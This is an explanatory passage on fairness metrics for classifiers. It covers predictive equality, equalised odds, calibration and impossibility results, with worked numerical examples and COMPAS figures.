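But the coin would have had higher false-positive and false-negative rates for both groups. It would have flagged only 50% of reoffenders, whereas COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white ones. COMPAS classified 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants correctly, compared with 50% for the coin. These results don't excuse the gap that ProPublica found, but a court that considered only the gap would choose the coin because its false-positive rates are equal.

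### A better model with a larger gap

Suppose a developer replaces the original model with one that has an FPR of 2% in group A and 6% in group B, and a TPR of 90% in both. The new model makes fewer false positives and fewer false negatives in both groups.

| | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged in A | 60 of 600 | 12 of 600 |
| Wrongly flagged in B | 80 of 800 | 48 of 800 |
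| Missed in A | 80 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Missed in B | 40 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Accuracy in A | 86% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy in B | 88% | 93.2% |
| Predictive Equality difference | 0 points | 4 points |

Total errors fall from 260 to 120, but the Predictive Equality difference rises from 0 to 4 points. Someone who chose the model with the smaller difference would keep the original, and would also choose a coin flip over the improved model.

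Someone who values equality for its own sake could reply that the metric has correctly detected a new inequality. Under the improved model, a person without the trait is three times as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A, whereas the original model gave both groups the same risk. That is a reasonable concern and a good reason to investigate group B's higher rate, but not much of a reason to go back to the original model. Going back would raise the risk of a wrong flag from 6% to 10% for people in group B who lack the trait, and nobody in group A would benefit.

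Economists call an option Pareto-dominated if another option is better for someone and worse for nobody. If we compare groups' error rates instead of people's welfare, the improved model dominates the original. Hu and Chen (2019) prove in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that always preferring the "more fair" classifier can lead to Pareto-dominated choices.

Hu and Chen studied support vector machines, models that separate two classes by drawing a boundary between them, and limited how unequal the groups could be on a fairness measure. In some cases, tightening the limit gave both groups fewer positive decisions. Hu and Chen treat a positive decision as a benefit, such as a loan, and count these benefits rather than errors. Their result supports the general objection to choosing a model by equality alone, but it does not show that both groups' error rates get worse.

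*What is Fair?* (2019) makes the same objection about accuracy. It plots each classifier's accuracy for one group against its accuracy for the other, and notes that a classifier with unequal accuracies can be more accurate for both groups than the one strict equality would require. If the true labels were coin flips, no classifier could predict them, so expected accuracy would be 50% in both groups.

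The choice of metric can also reverse which of the two models in the worked example ranks as more equal. The accuracy gap between groups is 2 points for the original model and 1.6 points for the improved one, so the improved model is slightly more equal by that measure.

### Whether the metric was meant to measure accuracy

One reply to this criticism is that the Predictive Equality difference is meant to show only whether people who lack the trait face the same risk of a wrong flag in each group, not how accurate the predictions are. A coin flip gives them the same risk in each group, so zero is the correct result.

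There is good evidence for this reply in the paper that gave the criterion its name. Corbett-Davies and colleagues observe that many decision rules satisfy any given fairness criterion, so a policymaker still has to choose among them. They assume that the policymaker will pick the rule with the highest "immediate utility", which is the expected benefit of the crimes prevented minus the cost of detention:

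u = E[Y × d] − c × E[d]

Y is 1 if the person would commit a violent crime if released, d is the probability that the rule detains them, and c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. The rule chosen is the one with the highest utility among those that satisfy predictive equality.

Suppose that a flag in the worked example means detention, that the trait is a future violent crime, and that c is 0.5. Over all 2,000 people, the original model detains 620 and prevents 480 crimes, so its utility is 480 − 0.5 × 620 = 170. The half-random model scores 100, flagging no one scores 0, and the coin flip scores −200. All four have a gap of zero, but the policymaker would clearly prefer the original model. The improved model would score 240, but a strict requirement of equal false-positive rates would exclude it.

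Mittelstadt and colleagues also argue that people use machine learning because they want good predictions, and that otherwise they could assign outcomes arbitrarily. An organisation that pays for a fraud detector will presumably notice if it predicts no better than chance.

Part of the confusion comes from the terminology. Corbett-Davies and colleagues define predictive equality as equal "accuracy of decisions" across racial groups, measured by the false-positive rate, and *Machine learning fairness notions* also describes it as a check on whether accuracy is equal. In the half-random model, the false-positive rates are equal, but accuracy is 86% in one group and 74% in the other. A reader who took "accuracy of decisions" in its ordinary sense would wrongly conclude from a gap of zero that the model is equally accurate for both groups.

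### Diagnosing, selecting and certifying models

The reply holds if an auditor treats the gap as a diagnostic and reads it beside the rates. The 21-point gap in COMPAS was a good reason to investigate, and ProPublica published the counts behind it, so readers could calculate the other error rates. Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider measures of equality a helpful warning that a system may be harming groups in different ways. They are concerned about using such measures to decide which model to deploy.

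The auditor needs more than the two false-positive rates, though. The auditor could detect the coin flip from its 50% rate in both groups, but the half-random model has a 10% rate in both groups, the same as the original. The difference shows only in the true-positive rates, which are 80% in group A and 10% in group B. The fairmetrics function's output includes both groups' false-positive rates, so an auditor could use it to detect false positives that are common in both groups, but not missed cases.

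Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that fairness reports tend to reduce each group's measurements to a single measure of the inequality between groups. A reader then cannot tell who gained or lost when the gap changed. If a developer reports only that the gap in false-positive rates fell from 4 percentage points to zero, group B's rate may have fallen from 6% to 2%, or group A's may have risen from 2% to 6%. In the second case, an example of levelling down, the developer closed the gap by wrongly flagging more people in group A.

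The reply fails when people choose a model by the gap alone. They can do this unintentionally, because much model-building software compares versions by a single number. Fairlearn's *Making Derived Metrics* explains that hyperparameter tuners, programs that try different settings for a model, often work this way, and it provides a function that produces such a number. Fairlearn's *Defining custom fairness metrics* lists four ways to combine the groups' results: the lowest value, the highest value, the difference and the ratio.

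If a developer tells the tuner to minimise the difference in false-positive rates, a version that flags no one will beat the improved model. Minimising the highest false-positive rate of any group would partly solve this, because it counts errors even when the groups share them equally. The improved model would then score 6%, the original 10% and the coin flip 50%, which is a sensible order. But the half-random model would tie with the original at 10%, and flagging no one would still win with 0%, because the measure ignores missed cases.

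A developer could instead combine the gap with overall accuracy, much as the US National Institute of Justice did in its forecasting contest. If the score is accuracy multiplied by 1 minus the gap, the improved model in the worked example scores about 90% (94% × 0.96), and the original model scores 87%.

Overall accuracy can still hide poor performance in a small group. Suppose group B made up only 5% of the population. The original model's overall accuracy would be 86.1% and the half-random model's 85.4%, a difference that is easy to overlook. If the half-random model also found 85% of the people with the trait in group A, instead of 80%, its overall accuracy would rise to 87.3%. It would then be more accurate overall than the original and have the same gap in false-positive rates, while still flagging people in group B at random.

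Certification has the same problem as selection. If a regulator or client accepted any model with a gap below 3 points, all six zero-gap classifiers would pass, including the reversed model, which is wrong about more than 85% of people in each group. The improved model would fail. Adding a comparison of true-positive rates is not enough by itself to solve this. IBM's *Average odds difference metric* describes a related measure that includes both rates and gives 0 as the "best possible score", which a coin flip achieves.

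The European Union's AI Act does not necessarily prevent a provider from relying on a single gap, because it leaves the choice of metric to providers, to technical standards and ultimately to the interpretation of discrimination law, as Grazioso and colleagues note. However, a purchaser can ask for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each group. These are enough to calculate the gap, both error rates and the accuracy, and a developer who has calculated the gap on test data will normally have them.

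## Equalised odds and equal opportunity

Predictive equality compares only people who don't have the trait, so a model can satisfy it while finding 80% of the cases in one group and 10% in another. Equalised odds and equal opportunity also take into account the people who have the trait. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed both criteria a year before predictive equality got its name.

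A classifier satisfies equalised odds if its output is independent of a person's group once the truth is known. For a yes-or-no trait and two groups, this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 0, the equation covers people who lack the trait and is the same as predictive equality. With y = 1, it covers people who have the trait and requires equal true-positive rates (TPRs), a condition Hardt and colleagues named equal opportunity. Equalised odds is therefore predictive equality plus equal opportunity. Other authors call equalised odds "separation" or "disparate mistreatment".

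Hardt and colleagues defined equal opportunity with benefits in mind. They treat the positive outcome, such as repaying a loan, as the "advantaged" one, and the criterion requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. It sets no condition for people who would default. Because it is weaker than equalised odds, it usually leaves the lender more room to make profitable decisions.

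Recoding the data so that the other outcome counts as positive turns predictive equality into equal opportunity, and vice versa. Equalised odds does not change because it requires both.

### Each group as a point on a plot

Hardt and colleagues plot each group as a point, with its false-positive rate (FPR) on the horizontal axis and its true-positive rate (TPR) on the vertical axis. A perfect classifier is in the top left corner, where the FPR is 0% and the TPR is 100%. A system that flags no one is at the bottom left, and one that flags everyone is at the top right. On the diagonal between those two corners, the TPR equals the FPR and the flags are uninformative.

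On a ROC plot, predictive equality puts the two groups' points on the same vertical line, and equal opportunity puts them on the same horizontal line. Equalised odds requires both, so the points coincide.

| Classifier | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) | Position of the points | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10%, 80% | 10%, 80% | Coincide | All three |
| Half-random model | 10%, 80% | 10%, 10% | Same vertical line | Predictive equality only |
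| Improved model | 2%, 90% | 6%, 90% | Same horizontal line | Equal opportunity only |
| Coin flip | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | Coincide | All three |
| COMPAS (A = Black, B = white) | 45%, 72% | 23%, 52% | Neither | None |

The point for Black defendants is above and to the right of the point for white defendants because COMPAS flagged Black defendants more often, whether or not they went on to reoffend. The two points are at similar heights above the diagonal, 27 and 29 percentage points.

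A system can satisfy equalised odds at one decision threshold and fail it at another. Hardt and colleagues therefore also define the criterion for risk scores. A score satisfies it if, among people with the same true outcome, the scores have the same distribution in every group. Every threshold then gives equal error rates across groups. COMPAS has ten possible scores, so an auditor could check this with nine thresholds. Matsui Smola and Smola show that no finite number of thresholds is enough for a score that can take infinitely many values.

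### What the added condition catches

Equalised odds rules out the half-random model, whose TPRs differ by 70 points. Equal opportunity would also rule it out, but it compares only TPRs and so misses differences in FPR. *Machine learning fairness notions* illustrates this with an invented employer that selects one of two suitable women and one of two suitable men, so the TPR is 50% for both sexes. The employer also selects 94 of 95 unsuitable men and rejects the only unsuitable woman. These decisions satisfy equal opportunity, although the FPR is 99% for men and 0% for women.

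Fairlearn suggests that equalised odds prevents a model from selecting one group's members at random. That is true if the model does better than chance in the other group, but a model that selects at random from both groups at the same rate satisfies equalised odds.

Equalised odds can also force a developer to discard a good model. Suppose the recorded data don't help predict who in group B has the trait. Every possible rule for group B then has equal true-positive and false-positive rates, so the rule for group A must too. If the developer replaced the original model with one that flags no one, errors in group A would rise from 140 to 400.

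Hardt and colleagues see this pressure as an advantage. In their view, it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can respond by collecting better data. The argument is strongest for a lender, who loses money by giving up a good model. It is weaker for a hospital, because patients in group A would bear much of the harm, through missed diagnoses, until the hospital had better data on group B.

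Testing the added condition also takes more data when the trait is rare. In the worked example, the 95% margin is 3.2 points around the FPR gap but 6.8 points around the TPR gap, because only 400 people in group A and 200 in group B have the trait.

Equalised odds and equal opportunity can't show why a system flags people, even with unlimited data, because both depend only on the true outcome, the system's output and the person's group. Two systems with identical counts therefore get the same result, even if one relies on relevant evidence and the other on a stand-in for race. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this limit and prove that it applies to every test based on those three facts alone.

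### Uninformative classifiers that pass

Hardt and colleagues note that a system that gives everyone the same output satisfies equalised odds. So does any other classifier that puts both groups at the same point on the ROC diagonal, such as a coin flip.

Bargh and colleagues show how such classifiers can look especially fair. They start from the share of a group that the system flags, q, which depends on the group's base rate, p:

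q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

For a fixed q, this equation is a straight line on the plot with slope 1 − 1/p. In the worked example, the slope is −1.5 for group A, where p is 40%, and −4 for group B, where p is 20%. If the system flags the same share of both groups, the two lines cross only where the FPR and the TPR both equal q, which is on the diagonal. So when base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds can flag equal shares of both groups only if its flags are uninformative.

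At the random setting described earlier, where the TPR and the FPR are both 30%, the imaginary bank satisfies equalised odds and selects the same share of each group.

At a second setting, both groups still have an FPR of 30%, but their TPR is 70%. The bank selects more than twice as many of the applicants who would repay, and no more of those who wouldn't. This setting still satisfies equalised odds, but it selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the younger ones. An auditor who only counted the criteria each setting met would prefer the random one.

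### A lower bound on error

Matsui Smola and Smola turn this relationship into a lower limit on a classifier's errors. Let p be the base rate of the two groups together, and let Δ be the gap between the shares of each group that the system flags. Then

share of decisions that are wrong ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − Δ / base-rate gap)

The bound applies to any yes-or-no classifier that satisfies equalised odds exactly, provided that the base rates differ. Both gaps are absolute values.

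The proof has two steps. First, the formula for q equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). The FPR is the same in both groups, so the first term cancels when one group's share is subtracted from the other's. Δ is therefore the base-rate gap times the absolute difference between the TPR and the FPR. Second, the overall error is p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR. Replacing both weights, p and 1 − p, with the smaller of the two cannot increase this sum, and the result is never less than the bound.

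In the worked example, the original model flags 38% of group A and 24% of group B, so Δ is 14 points. The base rates are 40% and 20%, a gap of 20 points, and the combined base rate is 30%. The bound is 0.3 × (1 − 14/20) = 9%.

The model's actual error is 13%, or 260 wrong decisions out of 2,000. The bound is lower because it gives the FPR a weight of 30%, although 70% of the people in the example lack the trait. A model with an FPR of 0% and a TPR of 70% in both groups would have the same Δ and an error of exactly 9%. In general, the error equals the bound if p is at most 50% and there are no false positives, or if p is at least 50% and there are no missed cases.

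If a system satisfies equalised odds and flags equal shares of both groups, Δ is zero and the bound rises to 30%. Flagging no one also produces a 30% error. If Δ equals the base-rate gap, the bound is zero. Equalised odds alone therefore does not require any errors, and a perfect classifier satisfies it.

The bound can be far below the true error. The reversed model, which switches every decision of the original, also has a Δ of 14 points and a bound of 9%, but 87% of its decisions are wrong.

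The first step of the proof also gives a quick test for equalised odds. The TPR and the FPR cannot differ by more than 100 points, so under equalised odds Δ cannot exceed the base-rate gap. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, a gap of 24 points, while 51% and 39% reoffended, a gap of 12. These four percentages, which ProPublica published in its reply to Northpointe, are enough to show that COMPAS did not satisfy equalised odds.

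### Equal error rates without equal accuracy

The claim that equalised odds guarantees equal accuracy goes back to Hardt and colleagues, who wrote that it "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics". As the previous section showed, the original model satisfies equalised odds but is 86% accurate in group A and 88% accurate in group B. The accuracies differ because the model is right more often about people without the trait, who make up a larger share of group B.

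The difference in accuracy between groups can be larger. At the bank's random setting, the TPR is 30% and the true-negative rate (TNR), which is 1 − FPR, is 70%. With base rates of 10% for younger workers and 33% for experienced ones, the bank classifies 66% of younger workers correctly and 57% of experienced workers. At its better setting, the TPR and the TNR are both 70%, so accuracy is 70% in both groups despite the different base rates.

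*Machine learning fairness notions* repeats Hardt and colleagues' claim and, in the same proposition, states that accuracy must be equal across groups if positive predictions are equally reliable in every group and negative predictions are too. This is wrong for a similar reason. Suppose that 60% of flags and 90% of decisions not to flag are correct in both groups. If the system flags half of one group and a tenth of the other, its accuracy is 75% in the first and 87% in the second.

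Equalised odds guarantees that the average of the TPR and the TNR, often called "balanced accuracy", is the same in every group. For the original model it is 85% in both groups.

### Combining the two gaps into one number

Equalised odds involves two gaps, which developers often combine into one number. The common formulas give very different results. In this table, F is the first group's FPR minus the second's, and T is the same difference for the TPR. In the "worse for B" model, the FPR is 10% in group A and 25% in group B, and the TPR is 80% in group A and 65% in group B.

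| Summary | Formula | Half-random model | "Worse for B" model | COMPAS, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | | 0 | −15 | 21.4 |
| T | | 70 | 15 | 19.7 |
| Larger gap | The larger of F and T, ignoring signs | 70 | 15 | 21.4 |
| Average absolute gap | The average of F and T, ignoring signs | 35 | 15 | 20.6 |
| Average odds difference | (F + T) / 2 | 35 | 0 | 20.6 |
| Separation measure | (F − T) / 2, without its sign | 35 | 15 | 0.8 |

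*All values are in percentage points.*

Fairlearn reports the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates by default, as does *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). Fairlearn also offers the average absolute gap, which AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, calls the "average odds error". Either measure is zero only when both gaps are zero. If the groups differ in only one of the two rates, the average is half that gap, so a 10-point gap in false-positive rates alone would meet a 5-point tolerance.

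The average odds difference keeps the sign of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. The "worse for B" model wrongly flags more people in group B and misses more of those in the group who have the trait, yet it scores zero. AIF360 nevertheless documents a value of 0 as indicating "equality of odds". The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* describes zero as perfect fairness under equalised odds, but lists this cancellation as a limitation. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) avoids the problem by requiring both the average odds difference and the TPR gap to be zero, which forces the FPR gap to be zero too.

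The separation measure, from Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, has the opposite weakness. They describe it as an average of absolute deviations in the false-positive and false-negative rates, but their formula adds the two gaps before removing the sign:

SEP = ½ × | (FPRa − FPRb) + (FNRa − FNRb) |

The false-negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR, so its gap is −T and the sum is F − T. The measure is therefore zero whenever a system flags one group more often than the other by the same margin among people with the trait as among people without it. COMPAS came close to doing this. On ProPublica's counts, its FPRs differ by 21 points and its TPRs by 20, but the measure is 0.8 points. The measure detects a gap in balanced accuracy, which was 63.6% for Black defendants and 64.4% for white defendants. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use COMPAS records to test their own models, so a model could have a low SEP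 there and still show the kind of disparity that ProPublica reported.

Measures with similar names can differ in which gaps cancel. *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for Fidelity's fairness library, defines "average odds" with the opposite sign on the TPR gap from AIF360's average odds difference, so FPR and TPR gaps in the same direction offset each other. For COMPAS, Fidelity's definition would give 0.8 points, while AIF360's gives 20.6.

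Averages are especially unsuitable when one error matters more than the other. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of what data auditors need, uses average odds difference in a public health example because a false positive there limits people's access to resources. The FPR gap measures that harm directly, while an average can dilute that gap or cancel it out.

Fairlearn's developers discussed the problem in *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, a public exchange about adding an average to the software. One maintainer was "very surprised" that AIF360 let the differences cancel, and another generally advised people to compute the false-positive and false-negative rates separately. Separate rates are better because a single number cannot show which error rate differs or which group it affects.

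### Choosing by the error that harms people

Which criterion fits depends on which error harms the person whom the system assesses.

| Use | False positive | False negative | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detaining people predicted to commit a violent crime | Detains someone who would commit none | Releases someone who will commit one | Predictive equality |
| Accusing people of benefit fraud | Accuses an honest claimant | Misses a fraud | Predictive equality |
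| Dismissing staff predicted to perform badly | Dismisses a good employee | Keeps a poor one | Predictive equality |
| Hiring people predicted to be suitable | Hires an unsuitable applicant | Rejects a suitable one | Equal opportunity |
| Lending to people predicted to repay | Lends to someone who defaults | Refuses someone who would repay | Equal opportunity |
| Screening for a disease | Sends a healthy person for more tests | Leaves an ill person undiagnosed | Equal opportunity |

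Fairlearn recommends equal opportunity when extra false positives are much less likely to cause harm than missed cases, and equalised odds when the two matter about equally. Some entries in the table can therefore depend on the circumstances. If a positive screening result leads straight to risky surgery, a false positive is also serious and equalised odds fits better. Lending is less clear-cut than it appears in the table, because a borrower who defaults may lose a home. If a lender approves many more borrowers who later default in one group than in another, equal opportunity will not detect the difference.

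*Machine learning fairness notions* gives conflicting advice about predicting child abuse. In one passage, false positives are the serious error because the authorities may place the child in foster care. In another, they are less harmful than missed cases because they lead only to a needless intervention. Either can be true, depending on what the authorities do when a family is flagged. If they remove children from their families, equalised odds is the natural choice because both errors are grave. Equal opportunity may be enough if they only offer help, since missed cases then matter more.

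The survey also raises the objection that using equalised odds in hiring can preserve the inequality that left one group with fewer qualified applicants, though it notes that people disagree about whether a fairness criterion should address this. Suppose 16 of 20 male applicants and 2 of 20 female applicants are qualified, and an employer has nine jobs to fill. If it hires only qualified people, equalised odds requires it to hire eight men and one woman, half of the qualified applicants of each sex. An employer who wanted to reduce the inequality could instead hire both qualified women and seven of the qualified men. Everyone hired would still be qualified, but the true-positive rates would be 100% for women and 44% for men, so the employer would violate both equalised odds and equal opportunity.

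## Predictive parity, calibration and demographic parity

Predictive equality, equal opportunity and equalised odds all compare people who have the same true outcome. Predictive parity and calibration compare how often people with the same flag or score have the trait. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the system flags, regardless of their true outcomes. When base rates differ between groups, a system that meets one of these criteria usually has to violate another.

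### How the base rate links false positives to the PPV

In a group of N people with base rate p, the system correctly flags pN × TPR people and wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR. The number of wrong flags per correct flag, FP/TP, is therefore (1 − p) × FPR divided by p × TPR. It is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal gives an identity that Chouldechova used to explain the COMPAS figures:

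FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The original model in the worked example confirms it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p), the odds of having the trait | 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV, wrong flags per correct flag | 60/320 = 0.1875 | 80/160 = 0.5 |
| TPR | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| FPR, the product of the three | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The odds of actually being positive are 2.67 times as high in group A as in group B. With equal error rates, group B must therefore have 2.67 times as many wrong flags per correct flag, so the share of flags that are correct (the PPV) is 84% in group A and 67% in group B. If the developer instead set the PPV and the TPR to 80% in both groups, the FPR would be 13.3% in group A and 5% in group B.

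The identity implies that two groups with the same PPV, FPR and TPR have the same base rate. Matsui Smola and Smola set out two exceptions: a classifier with no false positives and one with no true positives. A model with an FPR of 0% and a TPR of 70% in both groups is imperfect, but its PPV is 100% whatever the base rates are. The groups then differ among the people it doesn't flag, of whom 17% have the trait in group A and 7% in group B.

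Predictive equality and predictive parity can both hold if the TPRs differ enough. Suppose group B keeps its FPR of 10%, TPR of 80% and PPV of 67%. For group A to have the same FPR and PPV, its TPR must fall to 30%. The system would still wrongly flag 60 people in group A, but it would correctly flag 120 instead of 320.

The identity also splits the COMPAS disparity into three factors. On ProPublica's counts, the false-positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, which is the product of the ratios for the odds of reoffending (1.63), the TPR (1.38) and wrong flags per correct flag (0.85). With equal PPVs and equal TPRs, the ratio of false-positive rates would have been 1.63. Chouldechova calls the gaps in error rates a direct consequence of using a score with predictive parity on groups that reoffend at different rates. That is true of the gaps taken together,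 but the base rates do not determine how much of the disparity appears in each error rate.

### When a score means the same in both groups

Calibration within groups requires people with the same score to have the trait equally often in every group. A stricter version also requires the score to be the correct probability, so that 60% of people with a score of 60% have the trait. A developer can relabel scores that meet the first version so that they also meet the stricter one.

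*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) finds that a model with low prediction error is often calibrated within groups without any extra step. A developer who only wants good predictions may therefore get a calibrated model and, as a result, a gap in false-positive rates between groups.

Suppose a calibrated model gives everyone in the worked example a score of either 84% or 4%.

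| | A, score 84% | A, score 4% | B, score 84% | B, score 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | 378 | 22 | 168 | 32 |
| Lacks the trait | 72 | 528 | 32 | 768 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 200 | 800 |

If the system flags everyone with the higher score, the PPV is 84% in both groups. But the FPR is 12% in group A (72/600) and 4% in group B (32/800), even though the threshold and the meaning of the scores are the same in both groups.

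Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity when flagged people have a range of scores. Suppose the system flags people with scores of 60% and 90%. Group A has 100 people at each score, so its PPV is 75%. Group B has 150 at 60% and 50 at 90%, so its PPV is 67.5%. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) show in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that, in general, no method of choosing a single threshold for all groups can equalise their PPVs.

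### Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar impossibility without using a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in the stricter version.
- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the trait have the same average score in both groups.
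- Balance for the positive class: people who have the trait have the same average score in both groups.

For scores, the two balance conditions are the counterparts of equal false-positive rates and equal true-positive rates. In the example above, people without the trait have an average score of 13.6% in group A and 7.2% in group B, so the score fails the first condition. It also fails the second, because people with the trait average 79.6% in group A and 71.2% in group B.

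The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the trait and y the average score of people with it. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the trait, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

For group A this is x = 0.667 × (1 − y), and for group B it is x = 0.25 × (1 − y). If x and y are the same for both groups, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone with the trait scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

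When the groups have equal base rates, the two equations are identical and many scores satisfy them. One such score assigns everyone the base rate. It satisfies all three conditions but gives no information about who has the trait.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound for calibrated scores. In each group, the average distance between a person's score and the truth (100% or 0%) is at most the larger gap in average scores divided by the gap in base rates. If the base rates differ by 20 points and the average scores may differ by only 1 point, the average distance is at most 5 points. In the example, the average distance in group A is 16 points.

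### Keeping calibration and equalising one error rate

A score can satisfy calibration and one of the balance conditions. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied what this requires when the developer cannot improve the predictions for the worse-served group. The developer can then only make the other group's predictions worse, which is levelling down.

Their method withholds information at random. To equalise the average score of people who lack the trait, the developer would have to raise group B's average from 7.2% to group A's 13.6%. If everyone in group B received the base rate of 20% as their score, the average would be 20%. The share of people whose score the developer must replace is therefore

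(13.6 − 7.2) / (20 − 7.2) = 50%

The developer picks half of group B at random and replaces their scores with 20%. The new scores are still calibrated, because 20% of the people in this half have the trait. But nobody in group A benefits. Among people with the trait in group B, the average score falls from 71.2% to 45.6%, and the gap between groups on that measure grows from 8.4 points to 34.

The method equalises average scores but can increase the Predictive Equality difference. With a threshold of 50%, the system no longer flags anyone whose score the developer has replaced. The false-positive rate in group B falls from 4% to 2% while the rate in group A stays at 12%, so the gap widens from 8 percentage points to 10.

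Pleiss and colleagues prove that, for a given level of error in the worse-served group, no other calibrated score does better. They tried the method on three datasets:

- On the Adult census data, they equalised a version of the false-negative rate between men and women. This widened the gap in false positives and raised the overall error.
- On heart disease records, they equalised a weighted cost in which a missed case counted three times as much as a false alarm. The costs for middle-aged and older patients were already close, so the change did little damage.
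- On COMPAS, they tried to equalise the average score of defendants who did not reoffend and found it impossible. The average for Black defendants was higher than white defendants would have had if every one of them had received the white base rate as a score.

The third case shows that calibration may be incompatible with even a single error-rate condition unless the predictions improve. Pleiss and colleagues recommend collecting more data or better features for the group with the higher error.

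Canetti and colleagues suggest deferring the decision on some people to another process, such as human review. In the example, the system could defer 250 people with high scores in group A and 250 with low scores in group B, leaving each group with 200 people with a score of 84% and 550 with a score of 4%. If the system flagged the remaining high scorers, both groups would have a PPV of 84%, an FPR of 5.7% and a TPR of 88%.

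This avoids the impossibility because the remaining people have the same base rate, 25%, in both groups. Canetti and colleagues did the same with the COMPAS data, deferring only Black defendants, only white defendants, or an equal share of each. They caution that equal rates among the remaining people do not make the whole process fair. In the example, a quarter of all cases still need a decision, and the people set aside are all high scorers in group A and all low scorers in group B.

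### An accounting identity for the gaps

The impossibility results show that some gap must remain, but not how large it is. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) derive a fixed total, the "total unfairness budget", that the weighted gaps must add up to. The calculation for a yes-or-no classifier has four steps, shown here for the original model.

The first step is to turn each flag into a probability. The model flags 620 people across both groups, of whom 480 (77%) have the trait. Of the 1,380 people it does not flag, 120 (9%) have the trait. This 9% is the false omission rate (FOR), the share of unflagged people who have the trait. Each flagged person therefore receives a score of 77%, and each unflagged person a score of 9%.

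Second, the mean squared error measures how far these scores are from the true outcomes, Y. It is the average of (Y − score)² over all 2,000 people, which comes to 0.109.

The third step is to multiply this error by a measure of how differently the trait is distributed between the groups. Group A makes up 67% of the people with the trait and 43% of those without it, a difference of 0.238. The result is 0.109 × 0.238 = 0.026.

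Fourth, divide the total among the gaps:

total = w₁ × PPV gap + w₂ × FOR gap + (PPV − FOR) × (w₃ × TPR gap + w₄ × FPR gap)

Each gap is group A's rate minus group B's. PPV and FOR in the bracket before the error-rate gaps are the overall values. There is one weight for each of four sets: flagged people, unflagged people, people with the trait and people without it. Each weight is the set's share of the population, multiplied by group A's share of the set and by group B's share. A gap therefore has more weight when the set is large and both groups are well represented in it.

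The original model has no gap in TPR or FPR, so the total comes entirely from the gaps in PPV (18 points) and FOR (8 points), which contribute 0.013 each.

The factor PPV − FOR measures how informative a flag is. For a coin flip, 30% of both flagged and unflagged people have the trait, so the factor is zero and the error-rate terms vanish. But the coin's mean squared error is 0.21, and its total is 0.050, almost twice the original model's. All of this total appears as unequal predictive value. Among the people the coin flags, 40% in group A have the trait, compared with 20% in group B, and the percentages are the same among those it doesn't flag.

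| Classifier | Total | From PPV and FOR gaps | From the TPR gap | From the FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-random model | 37 | 12 | 25 | 0 |
| Original model | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Improved model | 13 | 19 | 0 | −6 |

*All values are in thousandths.*

The first three classifiers have a Predictive Equality difference of zero, although their totals range from 26 to 50. The improved model has a difference of 4 points and the lowest total. This supports Elzayn and Goldin's main conclusion that greater accuracy shrinks the total to be shared out, even if one gap grows.

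The total is limited as a measure of fairness because gaps in opposite directions cancel, as they do in the average odds difference. The improved model's total is 13 partly because its FPR gap is negative, and the half-random model's total of 12 is the sum of a PPV gap of 25 and an FOR gap of −13. Elzayn and Goldin present the cancellation as arithmetic and do not claim that such offsets are morally acceptable.

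"Accuracy" here means the accuracy of the probabilities from the first step, which can be good even if the flags are wrong. The reversed model is wrong about 87% of people but has the same total as the original, because its flags carry the same information with the labels swapped.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the risk-score version of the identity on COMPAS and three other datasets. They trained four types of model, adding features in stages, and calibrated the scores for the population as a whole. As the models became more accurate, the total fell along the line the identity predicts, while its division between the gaps changed. Since the identity follows from algebra, the close fit mainly confirms the calculations.

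In their second, more informative experiment, they applied methods from Fairlearn and AIF360 that reduce particular gaps, including one that targets the false-positive rate. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another, and they often lowered accuracy, which increased the total. When Elzayn and Goldin penalised a COMPAS model for unequal average scores among reoffenders, the gap among people who did not reoffend reversed direction.

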